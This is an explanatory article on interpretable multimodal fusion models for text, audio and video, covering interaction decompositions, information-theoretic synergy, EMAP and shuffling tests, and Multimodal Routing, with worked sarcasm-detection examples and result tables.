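# Interpretable multimodal fusion models: showing which combinations of text, sound and video drive a prediction

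## How fusion models combine text, sound and video, and what an explanation should show

A multimodal fusion model is a machine-learning model that makes one prediction from several kinds of input, called modalities. Given a short video of a person talking, it might use the text of the words, the audio of the voice and the video of the face to estimate how much the speaker liked a film, which emotion the speaker feels, or whether a remark is sarcastic. Fusion is the step at which the model combines information from the modalities. Cancer researchers also use fusion, combining images of tissue with genetic data to predict the course of a patient's disease.

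Most fusion models output a prediction without showing what produced it. A user who sees the prediction "negative" cannot tell whether it came from the words, the voice, the face or some clash between them. Such models are opaque, meaning that their structure does not separate the contributions of modalities and their combinations. Designers of interpretable fusion models try to separate these contributions by giving each modality and each combination its own component, often with a relevance score that measures the component's importance. Whether the scores mean what they seem to mean depends on what exactly a combination contributes, which is harder to define than it seems.

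### Encoders and types of fusion

Sarcasm is a good test case. Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)*, collected clips from television comedies and describe one in which the words amount to a compliment while the voice and face show indifference. Someone who reads only the transcript finds praise. Someone who hears only the tone finds a bored speaker, and bored speakers are usually sincere. The sarcasm lies in the mismatch. (Not all sarcasm works this way, as Castro and colleagues note. Sometimes the voice simply adds one more cue.)

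An encoder for each modality first turns the raw input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, because a model cannot combine a sentence with a sound wave directly. For their baseline models, Castro and colleagues took 768 numbers per remark from the language model BERT, 283 acoustic measurements, and 2,048 numbers from an image-recognition network. They averaged the acoustic and visual numbers over the length of the clip, so the vectors no longer show which word the speaker stressed. *I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary fusion in three stages: the encoders produce one vector per modality, a fusion function merges these into a single vector, and a prediction head turns that vector into the answer.

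Designers can merge modalities at different points. In early fusion, they join the features of all modalities into one vector and train one model on it. In late fusion, they train a model for each modality and combine only the predictions, for example by averaging them. In tensor fusion, they take the outer product of the modalities' vectors, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the others, and use the products as inputs.

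When a compliment is spoken in a flat voice, a late-fusion model that adds up scores gives the tone the same weight as it would with any other words. An early-fusion network can learn to give a flat tone more weight when the words are praise. Tensor fusion multiplies praise by flatness directly, so the network doesn't have to learn that combination.

Where a model fuses its inputs does not determine whether it uses interactions between them. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out that the output of a linear model trained on joined text and image features is exactly a text score plus an image score, so the model cannot respond to a mismatch between text and image even though it fuses them early. They add that a more powerful network could respond to a mismatch but may never learn to if simpler patterns suffice.

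Performance also depends on whether models are trained on the modalities jointly or separately. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, compared the two approaches on mixtures of samples whose composition they controlled. Ensembles of separately trained models fell far behind when the label depended on the combination of modalities. Jointly trained models did worst on a mixture in which half the samples carried the same information in both modalities. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competition during training, in which the modality that is easier to learn crowds out the other.

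### How MulT lets one modality attend to another

*Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Multimodal Transformer, or MulT, which later researchers often used as the opaque baseline for their interpretable models. MulT addresses the problem that words, sounds and images arrive at different rates, so a frown may come seconds after the word it belongs to. Many earlier models averaged the sound and video over the duration of each word, which loses such delayed connections.

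MulT relies instead on crossmodal attention. Take the direction from video to language:

1. A small convolution gives every word and every video step a vector of the same length, which also reflects its neighbours. The model adds a code for the position in time.
2. Learned matrices turn each word's vector into a "query" and each video step's vector into a "key" and a "value".
3. The model takes the dot product of a word's query with every video key, divides by the square root of the vector length *d*, and applies the softmax function, which converts the results into positive weights that sum to one.
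4. The word receives the average of the video values under those weights. In matrix form the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*)V.
5. The model adds this average to the word's own vector, passes the sum through a small network, and repeats the procedure over several layers. Each layer goes back to the original low-level video features.

Three modalities give six such directions, each with its own transformer. MulT then joins the two streams that share a target, such as the words enriched by video and the words enriched by audio. Another transformer processes each joined stream over time, and the last layers compute the prediction from all three joined streams. In the sarcastic compliment, MulT could enrich the word "great" with video from the seconds when the face stays blank, wherever they occur in the clip.

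The attention weights form a map with words on one axis and video steps on the other. Tsai and colleagues show one for a window of about six seconds, with high weights between words such as "movie" and "disappointing" and video steps where the facial expression changes sharply. The map shows only which video steps supplied the visual information in each word's vector. It resembles an explanation, but several other factors determine how much that information contributes to the prediction.

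The weights for a word always sum to one, so the video receives the same total weight even in a clip where the face is irrelevant. The weights also have no sign, so a high weight does not show whether the face raised or lowered the prediction. Step 5 adds the word's own information without passing it through the attention map. Each video-to-language stream therefore mixes what the words contribute alone, what the face contributes alone, and what depends on both. The final layers mix the streams again, and an effect that needs words, voice and face together can arise there with no corresponding attention map.

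### Single terms, pairs and triples

What a separate share would look like is easier to state in mathematics. Write the model's output as a function *f* of the text *t*, the audio *a* and the video *v*, and split it into eight parts:

f(t, a, v) = c + g₁(t) + g₂(a) + g₃(v) + h₁₂(t, a) + h₁₃(t, v) + h₂₃(a, v) + k(t, a, v)

Here *c* is a constant, and the three *g* terms are the unimodal contributions, the parts of the prediction that each depend on one modality alone. If the constant and the *g* terms are enough to express the function, the model is additive. Interaction is the part of the function that no sum of single-modality functions can reproduce. The three *h* terms are the bimodal interactions, and *k* is the trimodal interaction.

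A toy version of the sarcasm detector shows how the split works. Suppose it scores a compliment in a flat voice as 1 and everything else as 0, and that the four combinations of words and tone are equally common.

| Words | Tone | Constant | Words term | Tone term | Pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | Flat | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Compliment | Warm | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
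| Neutral | Flat | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Neutral | Warm | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

For the sarcastic remark, the interaction supplies a quarter of the score. But the model's predictions don't determine this split. Setting the constant and both single terms to zero and putting the whole score into the pair term would leave every prediction the same. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same function can therefore be given contradictory interpretations. It proposes using an old statistical decomposition, the functional ANOVA, which requires each term to average to zero along each of its inputs. This moves as much as possible into the simpler terms and leaves in the interaction only what they cannot express. The table above follows that rule. Without such a rule, a component labelled as an interaction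 can fill up with information from fewer modalities. This leakage makes a combination look more important than it is.

Under this rule, the terms also depend on the distribution of the data. If nine remarks in ten were compliments, with tone still evenly split and independent of the words, the pair term for the same sarcastic remark would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 and the tone term would rise to 0.45, even though the model had not changed. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the data distribution must be specified before the terms can be interpreted. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that two variables can be correlated without interacting in their effect on an outcome, and can interact without being correlated.

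An interaction can also contribute to the score without affecting accuracy. Removing the pair term from the table changes the four scores to 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, but a cut-off at 0.5 still sorts every case correctly. The pair term becomes necessary for accuracy if a warm-voiced insult between friends also counts as sarcastic, so that the label is "sarcastic" exactly when words and tone disagree. Both single terms are then zero everywhere, and an additive model can do no better than guess.

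### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A second vocabulary, taken from information theory, describes the data rather than the model. Information theory measures in bits how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) splits the information that two sources carry about a third variable into four amounts. Unique information (U₁ and U₂) is available from only one source, redundant information (R) from either, and synergistic information (S) only from the two together. Xin and colleagues illustrate these kinds with a film's poster and plot summary. Only the poster reveals that the film is horror, and only the summary reveals that it is a romance. Each suggests fantasy, the poster through a blurry figure and the summary through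 a mention of a "sorcerer". Recognising the film as a drama requires both.

For modalities X₁ and X₂ and a label Y, the amounts obey three equations:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

If the label is a fair coin toss and both modalities are exact copies of it, each modality alone carries one bit of information about the label, and so do the two together. Since none of the amounts can be negative, the only solution is one bit of redundancy and zero for the rest. Now suppose the modalities are two independent fair coin tosses and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match. Either toss alone carries no information about the label, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. Together the tosses determine the label completely, so the full bit of information is synergy.

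In most cases, the four amounts cannbe calculated from the three equations alone, as *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) explains. One of the amounts has to be defined independently, and there are several competing definitions. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought the framework to multimodal machine learning with a definition that works roughly as follows. It considers every distribution that keeps each single modality's relation to the label unchanged but lets the modalities' relation to each other vary. From these, it picks the one in which the modalities jointly carry the least information about the label. Synergy is the amount by which the information in the real data exceeds that minimum. For the toy sarcasm detector, which is a logical "and", this gives 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.31 bits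 of redundancy.

The method gives sensible rankings on real datasets. Liang and colleagues estimated 0.30 bits of synergy in the sarcasm clips of Castro and colleagues, more than twice the redundancy. In CMU-MOSEI, a large set of opinion videos, they found 0.49 bits unique to language and only 0.04 bits of synergy. The absolute figures are less reliable. On artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the same estimator returned 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 bits of redundancy, although the data contained no redundancy. Human judgement is also an unreliable reference here, because people who rated a sample of the sarcasm clips gave language alone about as much weight as synergy and hardly agreed with one another on either.

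### Synergy in data is not interaction in a model

Synergy is a property of data, while interaction is a property of a function. The two are easy to confuse because the exclusive-or is purely synergistic as data and purely an interaction as a function. They differ somewhat in the toy detector, where the pair term, which measures interaction, accounts for a third of the variance in the score, while synergy makes up about three fifths of the information.

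Barrett separates synergy from interaction more cleanly. In his example, two independent, normally distributed sources each have a correlation of 0.5 with a normally distributed target. The best possible predictor adds the two, with no interaction term, yet his formula gives about 0.085 bits more for the pair than for the two sources counted separately. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by that amount. The surplus arises because information is measured on a logarithmic scale. Once the first source has removed part of the variation, the second removes a larger fraction of what is left than it would have removed of the original. The surplus disappears when the contributions are measured as reductions in variance.

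A model can also contain an interaction when the data contain only redundancy. Suppose a model multiplies two bits that are always equal in the data. Changing one bit while holding the other fixed would reveal the interaction, even though the two bits carry the same information in the data. An experiment by Liang and colleagues is consistent with this distinction between model and data. On an artificial dataset whose labels were generated to be purely synergistic, an additive model still reached 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for tensor fusion. High synergy in a dataset therefore suggests that interactions may help, but it does not show that a given model uses any. A component trained to capture "synergy" also does not necessarily contain the *h* and *k* terms of the sum above.

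### Local, global, plausible and faithful explanations

A local explanation shows why a model made one prediction, such as labelling a particular remark sarcastic. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour averaged over a dataset. *Multimodal Routing* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2020) argues that users need both, and that local explanations are harder to provide. Averages can mislead, because a flat tone that pushes half the predictions up and the other half down may have a global score near zero.

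At either level, an explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model's output depends on, even if they don't look sensible. Researchers often confuse the two. In the sarcasm clips, the character Dorothy from *The Golden Girls* is sarcastic every time she appears, so a model could learn to recognise her voice and score well. If it did, an explanation that attributed its predictions to the clash between kind words and a flat tone would be plausible but false.

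Asking people to rate explanations will not catch this, because their ratings measure plausibility. Checking whether explanations help users will not catch it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds the same overemphasis on plausibility in research on language models' explanations of their own answers.

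Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, which some researchers had considered interpretable by design before others found reasons to doubt it. They also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Most tests of faithfulness alter the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

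### The recurring datasets

Researchers in this field often use the same five collections of short videos. CMU-MOSI, introduced in *MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016), contains 2,199 spoken opinions cut from 93 YouTube videos. Five online workers rated the sentiment of each opinion from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive), and the label is the average of their ratings. CMU-MOSEI is about ten times as large, with 23,454 YouTube clips rated for sentiment on the same scale and labeled for six emotions.

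IEMOCAP contains about 10,000 clips labeled by emotion. Researchers mostly use four of the labels (happy, sad, angry and neutral), and a clip can carry more than one.

MUStARD, a sarcasm dataset from Castro and colleagues, contains 690 clips from television comedies, each with the preceding lines of dialogue. Half of the clips are sarcastic. Two annotators labelled them all, and a third settled their frequent disagreements. The dataset is small enough that a few clips can change a result.

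UR-FUNNY contains excerpts from TED talks, and the task is to predict whether a line is funny. A line is labelled humorous if the transcript marks audience laughter directly after it (*Cross-Attention is Not Enough*, 2023). *MultiBench* (2021) reports more than 16,000 samples, but many later experiments use a smaller second version. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025) divides that version into 7,614 clips for training, 980 for validation and 994 for testing.

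## EMAP: testing whether a trained model needs interactions between modalities

Researchers have usually looked for interactions by training two models, a simple one that can only add up evidence from each modality and a more powerful one that can also model interactions between modalities. They then attribute the difference in accuracy to interactions. Hessel and Lee consider this weak evidence. The differences are often small, and they can come from random starting values or from how thoroughly the researchers tuned each model. A more powerful network may also extract more information from each modality on its own, which raises accuracy without any interaction.

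Empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP) examines a single trained model. It replaces the model's outputs with the closest outputs an additive model could produce, and the researcher then checks how much accuracy drops. A large drop means the model was using interactions to get answers right. EMAP requires no retraining and no knowledge of the model's internal structure, so researchers can apply it to opaque models.

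### Computing the additive version

For a model *f* that reads a text *t* and an image *v*, and a test set of *N* pairs, the additive version of the output for pair *i* is

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

The first term is the model's average output for this text across all the images, and the second is its average output for this image across all the texts. Both averages include the model's overall mean, so the formula subtracts that mean once. In functional ANOVA notation, the formula keeps the constant and the two single-modality terms and drops the pair term.

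The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every text paired with every image, including pairs that never occurred together. This gives a grid of *N*² outputs. Hessel and Lee use the model's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities.
2. Average each row, each column and the whole grid.
3. For each real pair, add its row average to its column average and subtract the grid average.
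4. Measure accuracy with these new scores and compare it with the original accuracy.

Hessel and Lee illustrate this with three pairs, where a score above zero means "yes". The real pairs lie on the diagonal.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

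For the second pair, the additive version is 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.60 = 2.1, down from 3.0. The other two scores change from −1.3 to −0.8 and from 0.7 to 0.5. All three keep their sign, so the projection doesn't change any predictions.

Hessel and Lee prove that no additive function approximates the model better than f̂ over the whole grid, as measured by the sum of squared differences. Another additive classifier may still be more accurate on the task, because the calculation of f̂ doesn't use the correct labels.

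### Containing an interaction and needing one

The toy sarcasm detector outputs the product of two independent fair bits, *t* and *v*. Its average output is *t*/2 for a given *t* and *v*/2 for a given *v*, and its overall mean is 0.25, so EMAP's formula gives *t*/2 + *v*/2 − 0.25. For a model that outputs the exclusive-or of the bits, all of these averages are 0.5, so the additive version outputs 0.5 for every input.

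| t | v | Product | Additive version | Exclusive-or | Additive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the product model loses no accuracy under EMAP, because its accuracy doesn't depend on its interaction, while the exclusive-or model's accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 50. A model can therefore have interactions even if EMAP doesn't reduce its accuracy.

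Such cases are common when the inputs are very simple. Hessel and Lee note that an additive score with a threshold can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits, all except the exclusive-or and its negation. But when they sampled more than five million random logical functions with three bits per modality, they found none that an additive model could fit perfectly. Additive models therefore cannot imitate most ways of combining two modalities, which makes it more surprising when one imitates a large neural network on real data.

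### Results on balanced and unbalanced tasks

Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy where interactions are necessary. They generated pairs of vectors and labelled each pair by whether its dot product was positive, which cannot be determined from either vector alone. A neural network classified 99.0 per cent of the test pairs correctly, while its additive version classified 53.8 per cent correctly, close to the rate expected from guessing.

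Hessel and Lee then tested LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text, on VQA 2.0 and GQA, two collections of questions about images whose designers tried to make both modalities necessary. Each question in VQA 2.0 comes with two images that lead to different answers, so the question alone doesn't determine the answer (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*). Projection cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3 to 41.0 per cent on GQA. These reduced scores were still well above the 23.4 and 18.1 per cent that always giving the most common answer would have scored, so LXMERT also drew a good deal from single modalities.

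The drop on VQA 2.0 probably overstates how much interactions help there. Hessel and Lee mention that models given only the question reach about 44 per cent on the full test set, slightly more than the additive version of LXMERT. An additive model trained for the task could presumably do at least as well as these question-only models.

The main experiment used seven tasks built from social media posts, which nobody had balanced in this way. For each task, Hessel and Lee trained an additive linear model and several interactive models, which can use interactions between modalities. The best interactive model was either LXMERT or a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, a classifier that can multiply features. AUC in the table is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

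| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its additive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: purpose of the post | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and caption | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of image and caption | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: what the image adds to the text | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
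| Reddit: which of two posts was more popular | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 600 posts | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions made almost no difference. In the last row, the interactive model beat the linear one by nearly five points, but its additive version kept almost the whole gain. The improvement must have come from processing the text or the image more flexibly. Comparing only the interactive and linear models would have wrongly suggested that interactions were responsible.

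The exception is the task of judging what an image adds to a tweet, where F1 fell by 2.4 points. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the drop. When Hessel and Lee retrained the model from a different random start, about a quarter of its predictions changed, but F1 fell by only 0.2 points. Projection changed only about one in seven predictions but lowered F1 more. On the other six tasks, the model and its additive version chose the same label in more than 95 per cent of cases, so their similar scores aren't merely the result of different errors cancelling out.

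Hessel and Lee stress that these results describe particular models on particular datasets and do not show that the tasks themselves are additive. They suggest that the tasks may not require interactions, that the models may have had too little data to learn them, or that the encoders may have been too weak to extract the features that interact. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and the models date from 2020. Hessel and Lee recommend that researchers report EMAP for their best model, together with single-modality and additive baselines.

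### Cost and mismatched pairs

With *M* modalities, the grid has *N* to the power of *M* cells. The 994 test clips of UR-FUNNY would need about 988,000 outputs for text and video, and about 982 million for text, audio and video. Hessel and Lee reduced the computation on larger test sets by repeatedly drawing random samples of 500 examples and averaging the results. Each sample takes 250,000 outputs for two modalities and 125 million for three.

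Nearly all cells in the grid contain mismatched inputs. In a sample of 500 pairs, only 500 of the 250,000 combinations are real. The rest might pair a question about a cat with a photograph of an airport, or one person's words with another person's face. The model never saw such combinations in training, so its outputs for them may be erratic. These outputs determine the averages and therefore the additive version, so a drop in accuracy could partly reflect this erratic behaviour. The mismatch is worst when the modalities are strongly correlated. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the terms of the decomposition also lose some of their independence from one another in this case.

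### What a single accuracy figure can hide

EMAP gives a single drop in accuracy for a whole test set. With three modalities, the projection removes all three bimodal interactions and the trimodal one together, so the drop cannot show whether the model needed words with voice, words with face, or all three. Researchers can also look for individual examples whose predicted label changes under projection. In the Twitter task, Hessel and Lee found one such example, a photograph of a dog that looked like a bear, with a caption that did not mention a dog. They suggest that the model may have needed both image and caption to make sense of the post, but warn against drawing conclusions from single cases.

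Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed criticism of EMAP in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. They object that it needs labelled data, does not explain single predictions and depends on how well the model performs. They also say it is limited to two modalities, although Hessel and Lee describe the extension to more as straightforward. InterSHAP, the measure Wenderoth and colleagues propose, masks modalities to calculate what share of the model's behaviour comes from interactions, whether or not these improve accuracy.

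EMAP and InterSHAP both detected interactions in artificial data whose label was an exclusive-or across the modalities. EMAP lowered a trained network's F1 by 43.5 points, and InterSHAP attributed 98 per cent of the network's behaviour to interactions. The measures diverged on data that contained no information about the label. The network could only guess, so EMAP lowered F1 by only 0.6 points, but InterSHAP still attributed 57.8 per cent of its behaviour to interactions. Both results are reasonable because they measure different things. The network had learned to combine its inputs, but this did not help it predict the label.

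EMAP alone can be misleading about rare cases. Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks on a real dataset to identify four types of blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements. Removing interactions with EMAP did not reduce overall performance, but by the team's own measure, InterSHAP, predictions for the rarest type relied mostly on interactions. Only 97 of the 7,132 cells belonged to that type, too few to affect the overall score. In another experiment, on intensive-care records, removing interactions slightly improved one model's predictions of mortality, even though InterSHAP attributed 11 per cent of the model's behaviour to them.

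Several recent papers use InterSHAP to argue that new training methods make models combine modalities more. *InfMasking* (2026) reports that its method raised the share of interactions from 0.25 to 8.91 per cent on the MUTE dataset and from 3.81 to 6.73 per cent on MAMI. But a higher share doesn't show that the added interactions help, as the guessing network demonstrates. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) compared four models that predict how long patients with brain tumours survive. The least accurate model had the highest share, 4.8 per cent, while the other three had between 3.0 and 4.5 per cent. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits Hessel and Lee's finding that better performance need not come from interactions.

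EMAP also cannot show which part of a network is responsible for a gain. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution*, studied a component that sends particular moments of sound to particular video frames in a model for recognising facial expressions. In one setting, adding the component raised average recall by 0.87 points. A version of the same size that sent identical averaged sound to every frame came within 0.17 points of the original, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore could not show that matching sounds to frames caused the gain.

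### The Perceptual Score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) introduced a related method that needs less computation than EMAP in *Perceptual Score*. They shuffle one modality across the test set. For example, each clip keeps its own words and sound but receives the video of another clip. The score for video is the resulting fall in accuracy. To compare models or tasks, they divide the score by either the model's original accuracy or the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They shuffle five times per example, so the 994 clips of UR-FUNNY would need about 15,000 extra outputs for three modalities, compared with 982 million for EMAP.

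The score can show that a model hardly uses a modality. On SocialIQ, a set of questions about social situations in videos, shuffling the videos lowered a model's accuracy only from 64.8 to 63.8 per cent, while shuffling the proposed answers lowered it to 56.7. Gat and colleagues then trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone, and it reached 68.7 per cent. Correct answers tended to sound positive and wrong ones negative.

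But the Perceptual Score measures how much a model relies on a modality, not whether it needs interactions between modalities. Shuffling either bit of the product model above lowers its accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, and the additive version loses the same amount because it makes the same decisions. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026) overlooks this difference. It replaces one modality with 256 random draws and treats any loss compared with the full model as confirmation of an interaction, although a purely additive model would also lose accuracy if the missing modality were informative. EMAP avoids the problem by adding the contributions of both modalities together before it measures accuracy.

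*SHAPE* (2022) also objects that the Perceptual Score averages opposing effects, which can cancel out. A shuffled input from an example with the same label may still support the right answer, while one from an example with a different label pulls the model away from it.

Shuffling has nevertheless remained practical for models far larger than those of 2020. Madaan and colleagues applied it to multimodal language models on 23 sets of multiple-choice questions about images. They prefer shuffling to blanking out an input because a blank image is unlike anything the model normally receives. The models needed the image and question together, and had little success with either alone, on only four of the sets. GQA was not one of the four, despite its balanced design. Given the right question and a random image, the models still scored 26 points above chance on it.

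## Multimodal Routing: weights that link each modality combination to each label

EMAP and shuffling test a trained model from the outside, whereas an interpretable fusion model contains weights that users can read for every prediction. An early example is the Dynamic Fusion Graph, which Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2018) introduced with the CMU-MOSEI dataset in *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild*.

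### The Dynamic Fusion Graph

The graph has eight nodes: words, voice, face, the three pairs, the triple and an output. An arrow runs from each combination to every larger one that contains it, and all seven lead to the output, which makes 19 arrows. Each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1, called an efficacy, which multiplies the vector sent along it. A small network computes all 19 weights from the three single-modality nodes at every step of the clip, so the weights can change while the speaker talks.

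Zadeh and colleagues plotted these weights for four clips. When the face was uninformative or contradicted the other modalities, the weights from the face to larger combinations fell. The weights from words and voice to the combination of the two stayed high in almost every case, while those from words or voice straight to the output stayed low. They took this to mean that the output does not rely on a single modality.

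The weights don't support that conclusion. The pair node for words and voice can pass on information about the words alone. A low weight also doesn't necessarily mean a small effect, because the next layer can amplify a weak signal. Most importantly, the graph's output only updates a memory, which the final layer reads alongside the output of a separate recurrent network for each modality. Information about the words can therefore reach the prediction by a path that has no displayed weight.

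On CMU-MOSEI, the model reached 76.9 per cent accuracy on two-class sentiment, slightly above the previous best of 76.4. But its weights describe only part of how information flows through the network, and they do not divide the prediction into contributions from words, voice, face and their combinations.

### Seven features and one concept per label

Tsai and colleagues designed Multimodal Routing in 2020 to show how much each combination of modalities contributes to a prediction. The model computes a score for each label as a sum of seven terms: one each for text, sound and video, one for each pair, and one for all three together. Its central procedure comes from capsule networks, an image-recognition design in which each group of neurons sends its output mainly to the higher-level groups whose output it predicts best.

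The model processes a clip as follows:

1. Encoders of the MulT type produce seven features: three from single modalities, three from pairs and one from all three modalities. Each feature *fᵢ* is a vector of 64 numbers.
2. Each encoder also outputs an activation *pᵢ* between 0 and 1, which scales the whole feature up or down.
3. For every label *j*, such as "strongly negative", the model keeps a vector *cⱼ*, called a concept. A learned matrix *Wᵢⱼ* converts feature *i* into a vector that the model can compare with concept *j*.
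4. A routing coefficient *rᵢⱼ* sets how much of feature *i* goes to label *j*. All labels start with equal coefficients, and the model computes a first version of each concept from them.
5. In the routing adjustment, the model takes the dot product of each converted feature with each concept. A softmax over the labels turns the results into new coefficients: rᵢⱼ = exp(fᵢWᵢⱼ · cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢWᵢₖ · cₖ).
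6. In the concept update, the model rebuilds each concept from the features routed to it: cⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ fᵢWᵢⱼ.
7. The model repeats steps 5 and 6. Tsai and colleagues used two iterations.
8. A learned vector *oⱼ* turns each concept into a score, called a logit.

Substituting the concept update into the last step gives the logit in full:

logitⱼ = oⱼ · cⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ oⱼ · (fᵢWᵢⱼ)

For sentiment, a softmax converts the seven logits into probabilities that sum to one. A clip can express several emotions at once, so the model converts each emotion's logit into a separate probability. A logit above zero then means the emotion is more likely present than absent.

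After training, *oⱼ* and *Wᵢⱼ* stay the same for every clip, while *pᵢ* and *rᵢⱼ* vary between clips. Tsai and colleagues therefore use the product *pᵢrᵢⱼ* as the local explanation. For the global explanation, they average the coefficients over the dataset.

### One routing iteration in numbers

Consider a small sarcasm detector with two features, one for the words and one for the pair of words and voice. It has two labels, "sincere" and "sarcastic". To keep the arithmetic short, let every converted feature be a single number instead of a vector. For a compliment in a flat voice, suppose the encoders and matrices give these values:

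| Feature | Activation *p* | Converted for "sincere" | Converted for "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Words with voice | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

With equal coefficients of 0.5, the first concepts are

sincere: 1.0 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.4
sarcastic: 1.0 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.7

The routing adjustment multiplies each converted feature by the matching concept. For the words, this gives 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 for "sincere" and 1 × 1.7 = 1.7 for "sarcastic". The softmax turns these products into coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. For the pair, the products are 1.4 and 5.1, and the coefficients are 0.024 and 0.976.

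The concept update then gives

sincere: 1.0 × 0.75 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.024 × 1 = 1.52
sarcastic: 1.0 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.976 × 3 = 2.59

If both output weights *o* equal 1, these are also the logits, and the probability of sarcasm is about 74 per cent.

A second iteration raises this probability to 83 per cent and lowers the words' coefficient for "sincere" from 0.75 to 0.61. A third would lower that coefficient to 0.42, and the words would go mainly to "sarcastic". This shift happens without any change in the words, because the "sarcastic" concept has grown and a larger concept produces larger dot products, which assign it still more of every feature.

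*Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (2019) tested several routing procedures and found the same tendency in capsule networks, with repeated iterations nearly always leaving each input connected to a single output. The number of iterations, which the designer picks, therefore partly determines the explanation.

### Accuracy close to MulT

Tsai and colleagues compared their model with MulT and with two simplified versions of their own. The first adds up the seven features, scaled by their activations, without routing coefficients. The second performs only one routing iteration. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

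| Model | CMU-MOSEI, seven classes | CMU-MOSEI, two classes | IEMOCAP happy | IEMOCAP sad | IEMOCAP angry | IEMOCAP neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 51.8 | 82.5 | 90.7 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 72.4 |
| Sum of features, no routing | 48.6 | 79.5 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 67.4 |
| One routing iteration | 50.6 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 67.1 |
| Multimodal Routing | 51.6 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 |

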